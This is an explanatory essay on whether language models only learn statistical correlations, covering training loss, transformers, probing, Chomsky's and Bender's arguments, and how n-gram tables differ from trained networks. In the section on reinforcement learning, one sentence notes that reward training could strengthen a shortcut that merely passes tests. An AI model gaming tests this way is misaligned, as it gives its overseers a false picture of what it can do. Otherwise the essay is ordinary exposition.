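# Whether language models only find statistical correlations, and how training a network differs from looking correlations up

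## What a language model is trained to do, and three things the claim can mean

A large language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and calculates the probability of each token that could come next. A token is a word or part of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models. What a model does depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, and it can have trillions of them. An automatic procedure called training sets the parameters while the model predicts an enormous quantity of text.

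Some linguists, philosophers and computer scientists conclude from this that language models only find statistical correlations in text. "Correlation" here means any statistical dependence between parts of the text, not only linear correlation. Whether they are right depends a good deal on whether the claim is about what a model learns from, what it outputs, or how it works inside. Telling these meanings apart requires some knowledge of how the models work.

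### Tokens, probabilities and the loss

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, give examples of how programs cut text into tokens. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". The older GPT-3 treats "940" as one token but splits "941" into "9" and "41", which they think explains much of the trouble such models have with long numbers. A model learns from a body of text called its corpus, which includes encyclopedias, academic articles, books, websites and computer code. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 2 (2023), which has 70 billion parameters, on two trillion tokens.

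Given the unfinished sentence "The boat drifted towards the bank of the", a language model calculates a probability for each token in its vocabulary, and the probabilities add up to 1. "River" might get 0.5, "canal" somewhat less, and "loan" about 0.001. To write text, the program picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the end, and calculates new probabilities for the longer text.

Training measures how bad a prediction was by the surprise at the token that actually comes next in the corpus, −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. If the corpus continues with "river", which the model gave a probability of 1/2, the surprise is 1 bit. If it continues with "loan", which the model gave 1/1,024, the surprise is 10 bits. The average surprise over all the tokens is the loss, or cross-entropy, which is 5.5 bits for these two cases together. A model that spread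 probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would have a surprise of 15.6 bits at every token, and a model with random parameters does about as badly.

The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text, so lowering the loss pushes them towards those frequencies. Suppose that "river" follows the boat sentence in 70% of cases and "canal" in the other 30%. A model that gives "river" probability q and "canal" probability 1 − q has an average loss of −0.7 log₂ q − 0.3 log₂(1 − q). That is 1.10 bits at q = 0.9, 1.00 at q = 0.5, and 0.88 at the minimum, q = 0.7.

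### How training changes the parameters

Researchers have no idea how to choose good parameters in advance, as Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains, so they start with random ones and let an algorithm make small corrections over trillions of predictions. The correction procedure is gradient descent. The program takes a passage from the corpus, calculates its probabilities for the next token and compares them with the token that is really there. It then works out a slope for every parameter, meaning how fast the loss would rise if that parameter alone went up a little. (Backpropagation is the method that yields billions of slopes in one sweep.) Last, it moves every parameter a small distance against its slope:

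new value = old value − step size × slope

A toy case shows the arithmetic. Let there be only three tokens and three parameters, one score per token. To turn scores into probabilities the program raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total, an operation with the name softmax. The corpus continues with "river". If natural logarithms measure the loss, the slope for each score is simply the token's probability, minus 1 for the token that really came next. One step of size 0.5 does this:

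| Token | Score before | Probability before | Slope | Score after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | 1.00 | 0.42 | −0.58 | 1.29 | 0.54 |
| canal | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| loan | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.16 | −0.08 | 0.14 |

The surprise at "river" falls from 1.24 bits to 0.90.

A real network calculates the scores in many steps instead of storing them as parameters, and it uses the parameters in that calculation for every other sentence too. The training step that makes "river" likelier here therefore also shifts the predictions for "The raft floated to the edge of the", whereas adding an observation to a table of counts changes only the entry for those words. The loss and the update rule don't prescribe a method for making predictions. A network that has memorized a passage gets the same loss on it as one that works out the continuation, if both give the same probabilities.

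All this is pretraining, and reinforcement learning now follows it. In the version Millière and Buckner describe, people rank several of the model's responses to the same prompt, and a second model learns from these rankings to give responses a numerical score. Training then adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers also use scores that need no human ranking, such as whether a program passes its tests or a calculation is correct. The model still outputs a probability for each possible next token, but training now adjusts it according to these scores instead of the next token in a corpus.

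### One sentence inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. If each word is one token, the boat sentence has eight tokens. The program replaces each token with a list of numbers, its embedding, and adds information about the token's position. At this stage "bank" has the same embedding as it would in a sentence about mortgages.

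From here on, each position carries a running list of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer of the network adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write a layer as two additions, which in simpler notation are:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + FeedForward(h′)

Here h is the residual stream at all positions. Because layers only add to the stream, its value at any depth is the embeddings plus everything the layers up to that point have added, and researchers can study those additions one at a time.

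Attention moves information between positions. An attention head multiplies the stream at each position by three matrices of parameters to get three shorter lists of numbers, called the query, key and value. For the position of "bank", the head multiplies the query there with the key of each token up to and including "bank", number by number, and adds up the products. It divides these sums by the square root of the list's length and applies softmax to get weights that add up to 1. The head then takes the average of the values using these weights, so if "boat" has a weight of 0.7, its value contributes most. It multiplies this average by a fourth matrix and adds the result to the stream at "bank", where the numbers can now differ from those for a bank that lends money. Several heads do this in parallel, with different matrices. The matrices stay fixed after training, but the program calculates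 new weights for every text.

The feed-forward part works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a much longer list of numbers, sets the negative ones to zero (in the original design), multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length, and adds the result to the stream. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) says these parts hold about two-thirds of a model's parameters. According to Barez and colleagues, attention mainly routes and combines information across positions, while feed-forward layers often transform it or retrieve facts. They also cite a 2021 proposal by Mor Geva and colleagues that feed-forward layers act as key-value memories, so part of the network may well behave rather like a store.

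After the last layer, the model uses only the stream at the final token, "the", to predict the next token. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives this last step as softmax(W · LN(h)), where h is that stream, LN rescales its numbers, and W is a matrix with one row per token in the vocabulary. Each row yields a score for its token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. "River" should get one of the highest.

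### Probes and interventions

The people who run a trained network can inspect everything in it, including every parameter and every number in the residual stream. Reading these numbers is not enough to explain how the network works, and researchers have two main ways of learning more.

One method is the probe, a simple predictor trained to predict some property from the network's internal numbers. To test whether the stream at "bank" distinguishes riversides from lenders, a researcher would collect many sentences containing the word, label each by hand, and record the stream at "bank" in each. The researcher would then fit a predictor, usually just a weighted sum, from the numbers to the labels. If it labels new sentences correctly, the numbers contain the information.

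A probe's accuracy is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) illustrates this with a hypothetical score of 87.8. Probes do fairly well even on networks with random parameters, and a probe can also memorise its own training examples. To check for memorisation, John Hewitt and Percy Liang train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels, which it can get right only by memorising, and subtract that accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. A probe that scored 95% on real labels and 90% on random ones would provide very little evidence about the network. Simple linear probes tend to do better on this measure than complicated ones.

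Better probes do not solve a deeper problem, which is that information can be present in the stream without any later layer using it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) trained networks on tasks for which a grammatical property, such as the tense of the verb or the number of the subject, was sometimes necessary and sometimes useless. Probes recovered the property about equally well in both cases. A successful probe is therefore only a reason to suspect that the network uses the property.

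To test for use, researchers intervene: they change the internal numbers and see whether the output changes as predicted. Barez and colleagues describe several ways of doing it. If a linear probe reads "riverside or lender" along some direction w, a researcher can delete that component from the stream,

h̃ = h − (h·w / |w|²) w

and check whether predictions that depend on the distinction get worse. Or the researcher runs a sentence about a lender, copies the component along w from there into the boat sentence, and checks whether "river" loses probability to words that suit a lender. Adding a multiple of w outright is a third option, under the name of steering.

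Interventions give much stronger evidence than probes, but they can still mislead. If deleting a component changes nothing, the network may hold the same information elsewhere. Quanta Magazine reports cases of "self-repair", in which researchers switched off one part of a model and other parts took over its function. If adding a component changes the output, the change may run through a route that the network does not normally use. A successful intervention is best read as evidence that the numbers it changed influence the behaviour, not as a full account of the mechanism.

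### Three readings of the claim

With this much in place, "it only finds statistical correlations" comes apart into claims about the training signal, the output and the mechanism.

If the claim is about the training signal, it means that a model can learn only from regularities in text. This is true by construction for pretraining on text, because the loss only compares the model's probabilities with tokens in the corpus. Reinforcement learning complicates the claim, because a human ranking or a passed test is not a regularity in a corpus.

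On the output reading, the claim means that a model produces a probability distribution fitted to text. This reading, too, is true of a pretrained model, as the 70/30 example shows. After reinforcement learning it needs a qualification, because training has also fitted the distribution to scores.

According to the storage reading, which concerns the mechanism, the network is a store of recorded associations and produces an answer by finding the right record. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) distinguishes retrieving an output, as a program does with a look-up table, from generating it. He finds the best-known statement of the sceptical view ambiguous. In it, Emily Bender and colleagues describe a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data. This could describe the task, which few would dispute, or the algorithm,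 which would be a substantial claim that might be wrong.

The signal and output readings can both be true of a system while the storage reading is false. Suppose two systems are trained on a written list of all the multiplications from 1 × 1 to 12 × 12 to predict what follows the equals sign. One ends up with a table of 144 entries, and the other with a procedure that multiplies. Both have learned only from regularities in text, and both output the same probability distribution, fitted to that text, with the same loss. The storage reading is true only of the first. Given 13 × 12, an example Yetman also uses, the table has no entry to return, while the procedure gives 156.

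This shows that inferring "contains only text statistics" from "trained on text statistics" requires a further premise. It does not show that any language model resembles the second system. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) calls that inference the "String Statistics Strawman" and objects that a probabilistic model trained on strings of words could still learn an internal system that generates hierarchical structure. Millière and Buckner call a wider version of the mistake the Redescription Fallacy. For example, a piano can be correctly described as hammers striking strings, but that is no reason to think it cannot produce harmony.

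In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) compare a language model to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers added colours and moulds and sold it as one. On this view, a model that developers have reworked to answer questions has become a question-answerer. That seems a reasonable account of what the model is for, but it does not count against the storage reading, because a very large table of prepared answers could have the same function.

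The philosopher Ned Block imagined such a table in 1981, a machine with a prepared reply to anything a judge might type. Yetman notes that a table can reproduce any finite function that a cleverer process computes. Good answers to a fixed list of questions can therefore never rule out a table by themselves. Real networks can also store a lot. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which networks learned the labels for huge sets of data points, even though the labels were random and there was no rule to find. They propose treating the idea that a language model is a real version of Block's machine as a null hypothesis, one to hold until evidence counts against it.

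The evidence that would count against the storage reading depends on how strict the store is meant to be. A strict look-up table returns a recorded value only for an exact key. Some sceptics mean approximate retrieval, where a new input gets the answer recorded for the input it most resembles. Yetman illustrates this with a translation program that has recorded French words for "cat" and "kitten" and meets "kitty" for the first time. "Kitty" shares three of its four letter pairs with "kitten" and none with "cat", so the program correctly returns *chaton*. He replies that such a program already represents features of its input, so it is not an alternative to the view he defends. One could add that the looser the match, the less the storage reading rules out, until any calculation counts as retrieval. But if the looser version has a definite rule for what resembles what, it still makes predictions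 that can fail. For example, a multiplication table that answered 13 × 12 with the entry for the nearest recorded problem, 12 × 12, would give 144 instead of 156.

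## Arguments that a system trained on text can hold only text statistics

Some critics think nobody needs to test language models for anything beyond stored associations, because training on text could not have produced anything else. Noam Chomsky made the best-known version of this argument in 1957, when a statistical model of English was little more than a set of counts. He thought such a model must lack grammar. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, thinks a model trained on text lacks meaning.

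### Colorless green ideas

Chomsky compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Neither makes sense, but English speakers treat them differently. Sprouse et al. note that people reject the reversed string, read it aloud in the flat tone of a list, and have trouble remembering it even after repeated exposure.

*How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2025) quotes Chomsky's argument about two strings, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Chomsky wrote that it is fair to assume that neither string, nor any part of either, had ever occurred in English, so any statistical model would rule out both "on identical grounds". Since only the first is grammatical, he concluded that being grammatical cannot be the same as being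 statistically close to English.

A model of raw word-pair counts does fail in this way. It estimates the chance that "ideas" follows "green" by dividing the count of "green ideas" by the count of "green". If the corpus contains "green" 5,000 times but never "green ideas", the estimate is 0/5,000. The model multiplies such estimates to get the probability of a whole string, so a single unseen pair makes the result zero, and both of Chomsky's strings get a probability of zero.

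But a statistical model does not have to give unseen pairs a probability of zero. Manning (2003), in *Probabilistic syntax*, identifies this as Chomsky's mistake. In 2000 Pereira, in *Formal grammar and information theory*, used a model that avoids it by putting a hidden word class between each word and the next:

P(next word | previous word) = Σ P(class | previous word) × P(next word | class)

The sum runs over all the classes, which no one specifies in advance. Training adjusts both sets of probabilities to make the corpus as likely as possible, and words that appear in similar places end up with similar classes.

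The following example of how this helps uses invented numbers. Suppose "green" leads to a noun-like class with probability 0.6, and that class produces "ideas" with probability 0.001. "Green ideas" then gets a probability of 0.0006 from this class alone, even if the corpus never contained the phrase. For the reverse order, suppose "ideas" leads to an adjective-like class with probability 0.01, and that class produces "green" with probability 0.002. "Ideas green" then gets only 0.00002. The correct order is 30 times more likely for this pair, and the ratios for each pair multiply across the string. Pereira's model rated Chomsky's sentence about 200,000 times more likely than its reversal. Each string has four word pairs, so an average ratio of about 21 to 1 per pair is enough to produce that difference.

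Even cruder statistics separate the two strings. Sprouse et al. put the probability of the reversed one, calculated from sequences of three words, about 38 times lower. (Trying the sentence on a current chatbot would prove very little, because linguistics textbooks have been quoting it for decades.)

Pereira's result refutes the claim about "any" statistical model, but it doesn't show that grammatical strings are always more probable than ungrammatical ones. Futrell and Mahowald give a counterexample from GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. It assigns the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵. The grammatical sentence is 64 times less probable because its words are rarer. Chomsky had a related complaint, which Manning also reports, that "New York" is more frequent in text than "Dayton, Ohio" for reasons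 that have nothing to do with language. He was right on this narrower point, because probability mixes grammar with word frequency, length and facts about the world.

To isolate grammar, researchers compare strings that differ in only one respect. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model that handles agreement should give "are" a higher probability than "is". The nearest noun is singular, and "keys" is too far from the verb for both to fit in a sequence of four words or fewer, so a table of such sequences can't connect them. Adding words between them causes the same problem for tables of longer sequences. GPT-2 gives the correct verb the higher probability in all but a few of the cases Futrell and Mahowald show, while people producing such sentences get it right 85% of the time. Futrell and Mahowald also warn that some tests of this kind are too easy. Simple word-sequence counts do fairly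 well on parts of BLiMP, a collection of paired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

### The octopus on the telegraph cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, claim that a system trained only on form "has a priori no way to learn meaning", and their argument would apply even to a model with perfect grammar. Form is the observable part of language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is what a speaker intends to achieve by saying it. Intents are usually about something outside language. If someone says "It's cold in here" to get a window closed, the window is not part of the sentence. Under this definition, understanding requires getting from e to i, but a corpus contains only the e's.

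In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is extremely good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

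The octopus can keep up small talk with A. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it can reply with the sort of praise B used to give, although it could not build the catapult or recognize a coconut. But when a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them, the octopus has no useful answer.

The story contains two separate claims. The first is a prediction about performance, that the octopus will fail when something new happens. Whether it fails depends heavily on what has passed through the cable. Two islanders might never have mentioned bears, but a modern corpus has trillions of tokens, with plenty about bears, sticks and self-defence, and a current chatbot can easily give sensible advice. The second claim is that the octopus would not understand its own answer, even if the answer were good. Giving good advice about the bear does not refute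 this claim, because Bender and Koller can reply that the corpus supplied the right form.

The second claim depends on whether meaning requires a link to something outside language. In *LLMs are not just statistical pattern matchers*, Chan (2025) draws on work by Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill to argue that much of meaning comes from relations between words. "Justice" and "wit" have no object to point at, and much of the meaning of "postage stamp" lies in its connections to payment, letters and delivery. She adds that models trained only on text recover key features of the geometry of colour, so relations between words can carry information about things the model has never seen.

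Chan also recommends a paper by Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen on how words refer to things. People routinely refer to things they have never encountered. Someone who knows of Aristotle only from books still refers to him, because a chain of speakers and writers leads back to people who met him. A language model gets its words from the same chain, so perhaps its words refer too. The octopus would then be referring to coconuts even though it knows very little about them.

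Bender and Koller's definition excludes most of this from the start, since even a dense web of relations between expressions contains no intents. Children don't learn language from form alone either. Bender notes in her lecture slides that babies need interaction, and that hearing a language on television or radio is not enough. This is good evidence about babies, but it doesn't show that no other learner could learn a language from form alone, given far more text. Chan accepts that there is "a lot of validity" in Bender and Koller's case and that current models lack grounding in fundamental ways compared with humans, but she rejects the conclusion that they are "just statistical pattern matchers".

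The pseudonymous blogger segyges says in *Polly Wants a Better Argument* that the argument is irrelevant even if it is true. His example is the Chinese government's use of language models for minority languages to monitor ethnic minorities. Whether that works does not depend on whether the models grasp communicative intents.

### Stochastic parrots

The octopus has had less influence than a phrase from the following year, "stochastic parrot", in which "stochastic" means governed by chance. The phrase comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which is mainly about the problems of ever larger models, such as their energy use and the prejudices in their training data. Its most famous passage says that a language model stitches together linguistic forms using probabilistic information about how they combine, but "without any reference to meaning".

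They define a language model broadly, as any system trained to predict strings, from tables of word sequences to transformers. They say these systems differ in the size of their training data and in how wide their influence can be. This definition is reasonable for classifying systems by task, but it doesn't explain how each one works.

In *Here's An Example Of How To Make A Debate Less Stupid*, Singal reports researcher David Manheim's complaint that people now repeat the phrase "often without any mental process behind it to specify what the argument is". Manheim wrote a paper to separate the arguments that the phrase can refer to.

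Bender still holds the view. In El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), she says chatbots seem to understand because people use context and knowledge when they produce language, so readers imagine a mind behind any text, even a chatbot's, where she says there is none. She blames the companies for encouraging the illusion, for instance by having chatbots say "I" and showing the moving dots that normally mean another person is typing.

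None of these reasons identifies a task that a model will fail. They concern how companies build the systems and how people read the output, so "stochastic parrot" here describes a kind of system rather than stating an empirical hypothesis, and a high test score is no evidence against it. The 2021 paper comes close to a testable claim when it says that language models succeed only in tasks that "can be approached by manipulating linguistic form". But unless someone specifies those tasks in advance, any task a model succeeds at can be counted as one of them. A description that no behaviour could contradict can't predict behaviour either, so people who use it to forecast what models will never do need a further argument.

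### From "trained on strings" to "represents only strings"

Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025) defend Chomsky's argument in *Large language models are not about natural language*. They describe language models as probabilistic models of "flattened" strings of words, and therefore not new. Andrey Markov published a statistical analysis of how vowels and consonants alternate in Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* in 1913. They argue that human language comes from a recursive function, one that can apply to its own results and so build phrases inside phrases. In their view, these structures determine what a sentence means, and language models do not form them.

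Futrell and Mahowald's reply, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, is where the name "String Statistics Strawman" comes from. They lay out the reasoning they object to in four steps, roughly these:

1. Language is a system that generates sentences from structural representations.
2. Language models, like Markov's, are statistical models trained on strings.
3. Chomsky established in 1957 that string statistics are not enough to characterise such a system.
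4. Language models therefore do not model language in this sense.

Pretraining does use strings, and language may be a system of this kind, although not every linguist accepts that. But the argument uses "string statistics" in two senses. In the description of training, the phrase refers to the data a learner receives. In Chomsky's result, it refers to what a model contains, which is counts of which words occur next to which. The conclusion follows only if a learner that receives only strings can contain only counts of strings.

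That added premise is false in general, as a probabilistic grammar shows. In one such grammar, a plural noun phrase is "the keys" with probability 0.8, and with probability 0.2 it is a shorter plural noun phrase followed by a modifier. The modifier is "to the cabinet" or "in the hall", with probability 0.5 each. The rule for noun phrases is recursive because it refers to itself. "The keys to the cabinet in the hall" uses the rule twice to add a modifier and once to stop, so its probability is (0.2 × 0.5) × (0.2 × 0.5) × 0.8 = 0.008. If a further rule says that a plural noun phrase takes "are", the verb is correct however many modifiers come before it. This grammar outputs only probabilities of strings, but it is hierarchical. Futrell and Mahowald also point to a large body of research on learning such hidden structure from strings.

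Being trained on text does not logically limit a network to text statistics. Whether a particular network has learned anything like a grammar has to be tested, and the result can differ between networks trained on the same text. Futrell and Mahowald describe a 2018 experiment in which Thomas McCoy and colleagues trained recurrent networks, an older design, to turn statements into questions. The networks learned a rule based on linear order. A rule of this kind, such as "move the first auxiliary verb to the front", works for "The dog will bark", but it turns "The dog that can swim will bark" into "Can the dog that swim will bark?" In 2025 Kabir Ahuja and colleagues used the same training data with a different, more realistic training objective, and their models learned the hierarchical rule.

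Bolhuis and colleagues have other arguments, so it is a bit unfair to call their whole case a strawman. Children learn language from very little input, and they go through stages of using structures that adults never use. A brain runs on about 20 watts, while xAI needed 70 megawatts for its computers in Memphis. These differences are real, but a system could differ from a child in all these ways and still hold more than text statistics.

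Bolhuis and colleagues argue that human languages base their rules on phrases, never on counting positions in a string, and that children cannot learn "impossible" languages with counting rules. Julie Kallini and colleagues, among them Futrell and Mahowald, reported in 2024 that language models learn English better than impossible variants of it. Citing the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers, Bolhuis and colleagues reply that the models did worst on text with the words of each sentence in random order, which is not a language at all, and that the differences for the structured variants were small or absent. Two further studies found that models handled backward English as well as normal English.

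If those results hold up, they are good evidence that language models lack a human learner's preferences, but weaker evidence about what the models represent. Reversing a sentence reverses the word order within its phrases but keeps each phrase intact and inside the same larger phrase. A learner that builds hierarchical structure and has no bias toward either word order should do equally well on the original and reversed text, and so might a learner that only tracks neighbouring words.

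Futrell and Mahowald also discuss a test by Elliot Murphy and colleagues that resembles Chomsky's original one. Murphy and colleagues ask a model to suppose that "glart" can mean both a kind of alien and the action of pleasing, and then to say whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald say they weren't sure how to answer. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the intended answer and added that the answer might change if the verb took its subject and object the other way round. The test sentence is unlikely to appear in any corpus, but Futrell and Mahowald acknowledge that a single prompt is weak evidence.

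### The argument from levels

Another reply to the critics starts from the observation that evolution and the brain also have training objectives, loosely speaking. Scott Alexander makes it in his 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. Evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction, yet people working on a maths problem are not thinking about reproduction. A closer parallel comes from predictive coding, a neuroscience theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input and correcting its errors. A child may learn to add partly because addition predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but the child is still doing addition.

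By the same reasoning, next-token prediction shaped what happens inside a language model but doesn't describe it. Alexander's example is a study by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, of how Claude predicts where a line of text will break, which is a literal case of next-token prediction. The researchers found that Claude represents the relevant quantities along helix-shaped curves in a six-dimensional space and compares them by rotating those curves, a method that would be hard to guess from the training objective.

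This is a good argument against inferring the mechanism from the objective, but it works against optimists as well, because the same objective can also produce a store of memorized sums. Alexander's claim that the inside of a model "probably looks like a world-model" is a conjecture, and line breaks are one case. The analogy also doesn't answer Bender and Koller's octopus argument, which was about the difference in input. A brain that predicts its next sensation gets light and sound from the things themselves, whereas a model in pretraining gets text about them.

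### The argument from reinforcement learning

Chan argues that the training input has changed since Bender and Koller wrote. She gives the example of Grok 4 (2025), for which xAI used half of the training computation on reinforcement learning. In this phase, a model tries sequences of actions, some of which never appeared in its pretraining data, and receives rewards for those that work. She concludes that such a model is oriented towards goals instead of merely learning statistics, and that the rewards give it meaningful grounding.

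The criticism that a model has only ever received regularities in text fits the models of 2020, but the training signal has changed since then.

It is less clear how much grounding a reward provides. For a maths problem, the reward may be one number that records whether the final answer was correct. That number connects the model's output to a fact outside the corpus, but it carries very little information and doesn't show the model the things that words refer to. Bender and Koller could also question whether a reward involves any communicative intent. The reward also doesn't indicate how the model reached its answer. Training that raises the probability of successful outputs might build a new procedure or make the model use an existing one more often. It could even strengthen a shortcut that happens to pass the tests.

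### Meaning and mechanism

A thought experiment shows why examining a network's internals cannot settle the dispute about meaning. Suppose a random number generator happened to produce exactly the parameters of a trained language model. The two networks would assign the same probabilities to every text and give the same result under every probe and intervention. But on the view that words refer through a chain of earlier speakers, only the trained network can refer to bears, because no such chain leads to the other one. On Piantadosi and Hill's view, which puts much of meaning in relations between concepts, the two would be much more alike in meaning.

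They would not have this difficulty with the storage reading. A network that had the same weights by chance would use the same method as the trained one, whether that is multiplying or looking up the nearest recorded problem. Researchers can use interventions to find out which method it is.

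## Predicting text from a table of counts

An n-gram model is a language model that really is a store of recorded statistics. It predicts each token from the n − 1 tokens before it, using a table of how often each token followed them in the corpus. Suppose "the cat" occurs ten times in a small corpus, and the next word is "sat" six times, "ran" three times and "slept" once. A model with n = 3 then gives

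P(sat | the cat) = count("the cat sat") / count("the cat") = 6/10 = 0.6

and, in the same way, 0.3 for "ran" and 0.1 for "slept". To build the table, a program only has to read through the corpus and count. Gradient descent works very differently, but it can end up with exactly the same numbers.

### Training a table

Take a model with one parameter, a score, for every pair of context and next token. To keep the arithmetic short, let the vocabulary contain only the three verbs. Softmax and the slopes work as in the "river" example: the slope for each score is the token's probability, minus 1 for the token that really came next. Now average over the ten occurrences of "the cat". "Sat" came next in six of them, so the average slope for its score is p(sat) − 0.6. In general, if s(w) is the score of token w,

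slope for s(w) = p(w) − count(context, w) / count(context)

The slope is zero only where the probability equals the frequency in the corpus. While p(sat) is below 0.6 the slope is negative, so gradient descent raises the score, and above 0.6 it lowers it. The loss of this model is bowl-shaped, so there is no other low point to get stuck in. Starting from equal scores, with a step size of 1, the probabilities develop like this:

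| Steps | sat | ran | slept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| limit | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The loss falls from 1.58 bits to 1.30 and cannot go lower. (With a larger vocabulary, a token that never follows "the cat" has a frequency of 0. Its slope is always positive, so its probability keeps shrinking without ever reaching zero.)

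This model only stores correlations, even though gradient descent set every parameter. It became a table because no two contexts had a parameter in common, whereas contexts in a real network share parameters.

### What happens when contexts share parameters

Give each context c a short list of numbers h(c), and each token w a list a(w) of the same length. The score is now the sum of the products,

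s(w | c) = h(c) · a(w)

which is also the form of the last step in a transformer. Let the lists for three contexts be

h(the cat) = (0.8, 0.6, 0)

h(the kitten) = (0.6, 0.8, 0)

h(the treaty) = (0, 0, 1)

For now these stay fixed, and training changes only the tokens' lists, which start at zero. The corpus contains "the cat" ten times, as before, but never "the kitten" or "the treaty".

The score depends on each number in a(w) in proportion to the matching number in h(the cat). The slope for the k-th number in a(w) is therefore the old slope multiplied by the k-th number in h(the cat). Writing f(w) for the frequency of w after "the cat" and η for the step size, one step changes the list by

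Δa(w) = −η (p(w) − f(w)) h(the cat)

But a(w) also enters the score of w after every other context c′, and that score changes by

Δs(w | c′) = h(c′) · Δa(w) = −η (p(w) − f(w)) × [h(c′) · h(the cat)]

The part before the brackets is the change that the entry for "the cat" in the trained table would undergo. The product in the brackets, which one could call the overlap, is the fraction of that change that carries over to c′. For "the kitten" it is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. The first step raises the score of "sat" by 0.267 after "the cat" and by 0.256 after "the kitten". When training on "the cat" is complete, the model gives these probabilities:

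| Context | Overlap with "the cat" | sat | ran | slept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the cat | 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| the kitten | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| the treaty | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The corpus never contained the phrase "the kitten", so a table of counts has no entry for it, and predicting from the table would mean dividing 0 by 0. The trained model still gives a definite prediction for the phrase.

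The table is the special case where any two different contexts have an overlap of 0. This requires each context's list to be as long as the number of contexts, with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. If the lists are shorter, some overlaps can't be 0, so training on one context changes the predictions for others.

In a real network the lists h(c) are not fixed. They come out of the attention and feed-forward layers, and training changes those as well. For small steps the result has the same form,

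Δs(w | c′) ≈ −η Σ (p(v) − f(v)) × [slopes of s(w | c′) · slopes of s(v | c)]

where the sum runs over all tokens v and the brackets now contain the slopes of the two scores for every parameter in the network. Training also brings the lists of similar contexts together. The slope for the k-th number in h(c) is the sum of (p(w) − f(w)) × a_k(w) over all tokens, so two contexts with the same continuations get pushed in similar directions. "The kitten" could get a list close to that of "the cat" because other phrases with "kitten" in them, such as "a kitten sat", have continuations like those of phrases with "cat". (Lists of this kind for single words are word vectors.)

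Sharing can also make predictions worse. If kittens mostly sleep, what the network carries over from "the cat" is wrong until enough text about kittens corrects it. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) gives an idea of the size of such effects. Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, trained small transformers on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories that GPT-4 wrote. He then gave them single tokens and compared their predictions with the table for n = 2. The predictions of a transformer that could only use one token of context were close to the table. Those of a normal transformer, which had nearly always met those tokens inside longer passages, were much further from it. Both transformers matched the table less closely on rare tokens.

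Parameter sharing refutes the strict storage reading, on which an unrecorded key has no answer, but it doesn't refute the looser idea of approximate retrieval. In the toy model with fixed lists, each score is a sum of past corrections, weighted by how much each correction's context overlaps with the current one. This is retrieval by resemblance, with a definite rule for measuring resemblance. In a network, that rule changes during training, and there are several layers of calculation between the words and the lists, so the derivation can't show whether "retrieval" is still a useful description.

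### Where the table runs out

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²³, possible five-token contexts. A corpus of 5 trillion tokens contains at most 5 trillion of them, or about one in 60 billion. This ratio greatly overstates the shortage of data, because most possible contexts are gibberish that nobody would write. But ordinary new text is still full of five-token sequences that no corpus contains, and the shortage gets worse with each token added to the context.

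The traditional remedy is smoothing, which moves some probability from recorded continuations to unrecorded ones. The crudest version adds 1 to every count, which moves far more probability than better methods do. The probability of "sat" after "the cat" becomes (6 + 1) / (10 + 50,000), or 0.00014, and the tokens that never followed "the cat" together get 99.97% of the probability.

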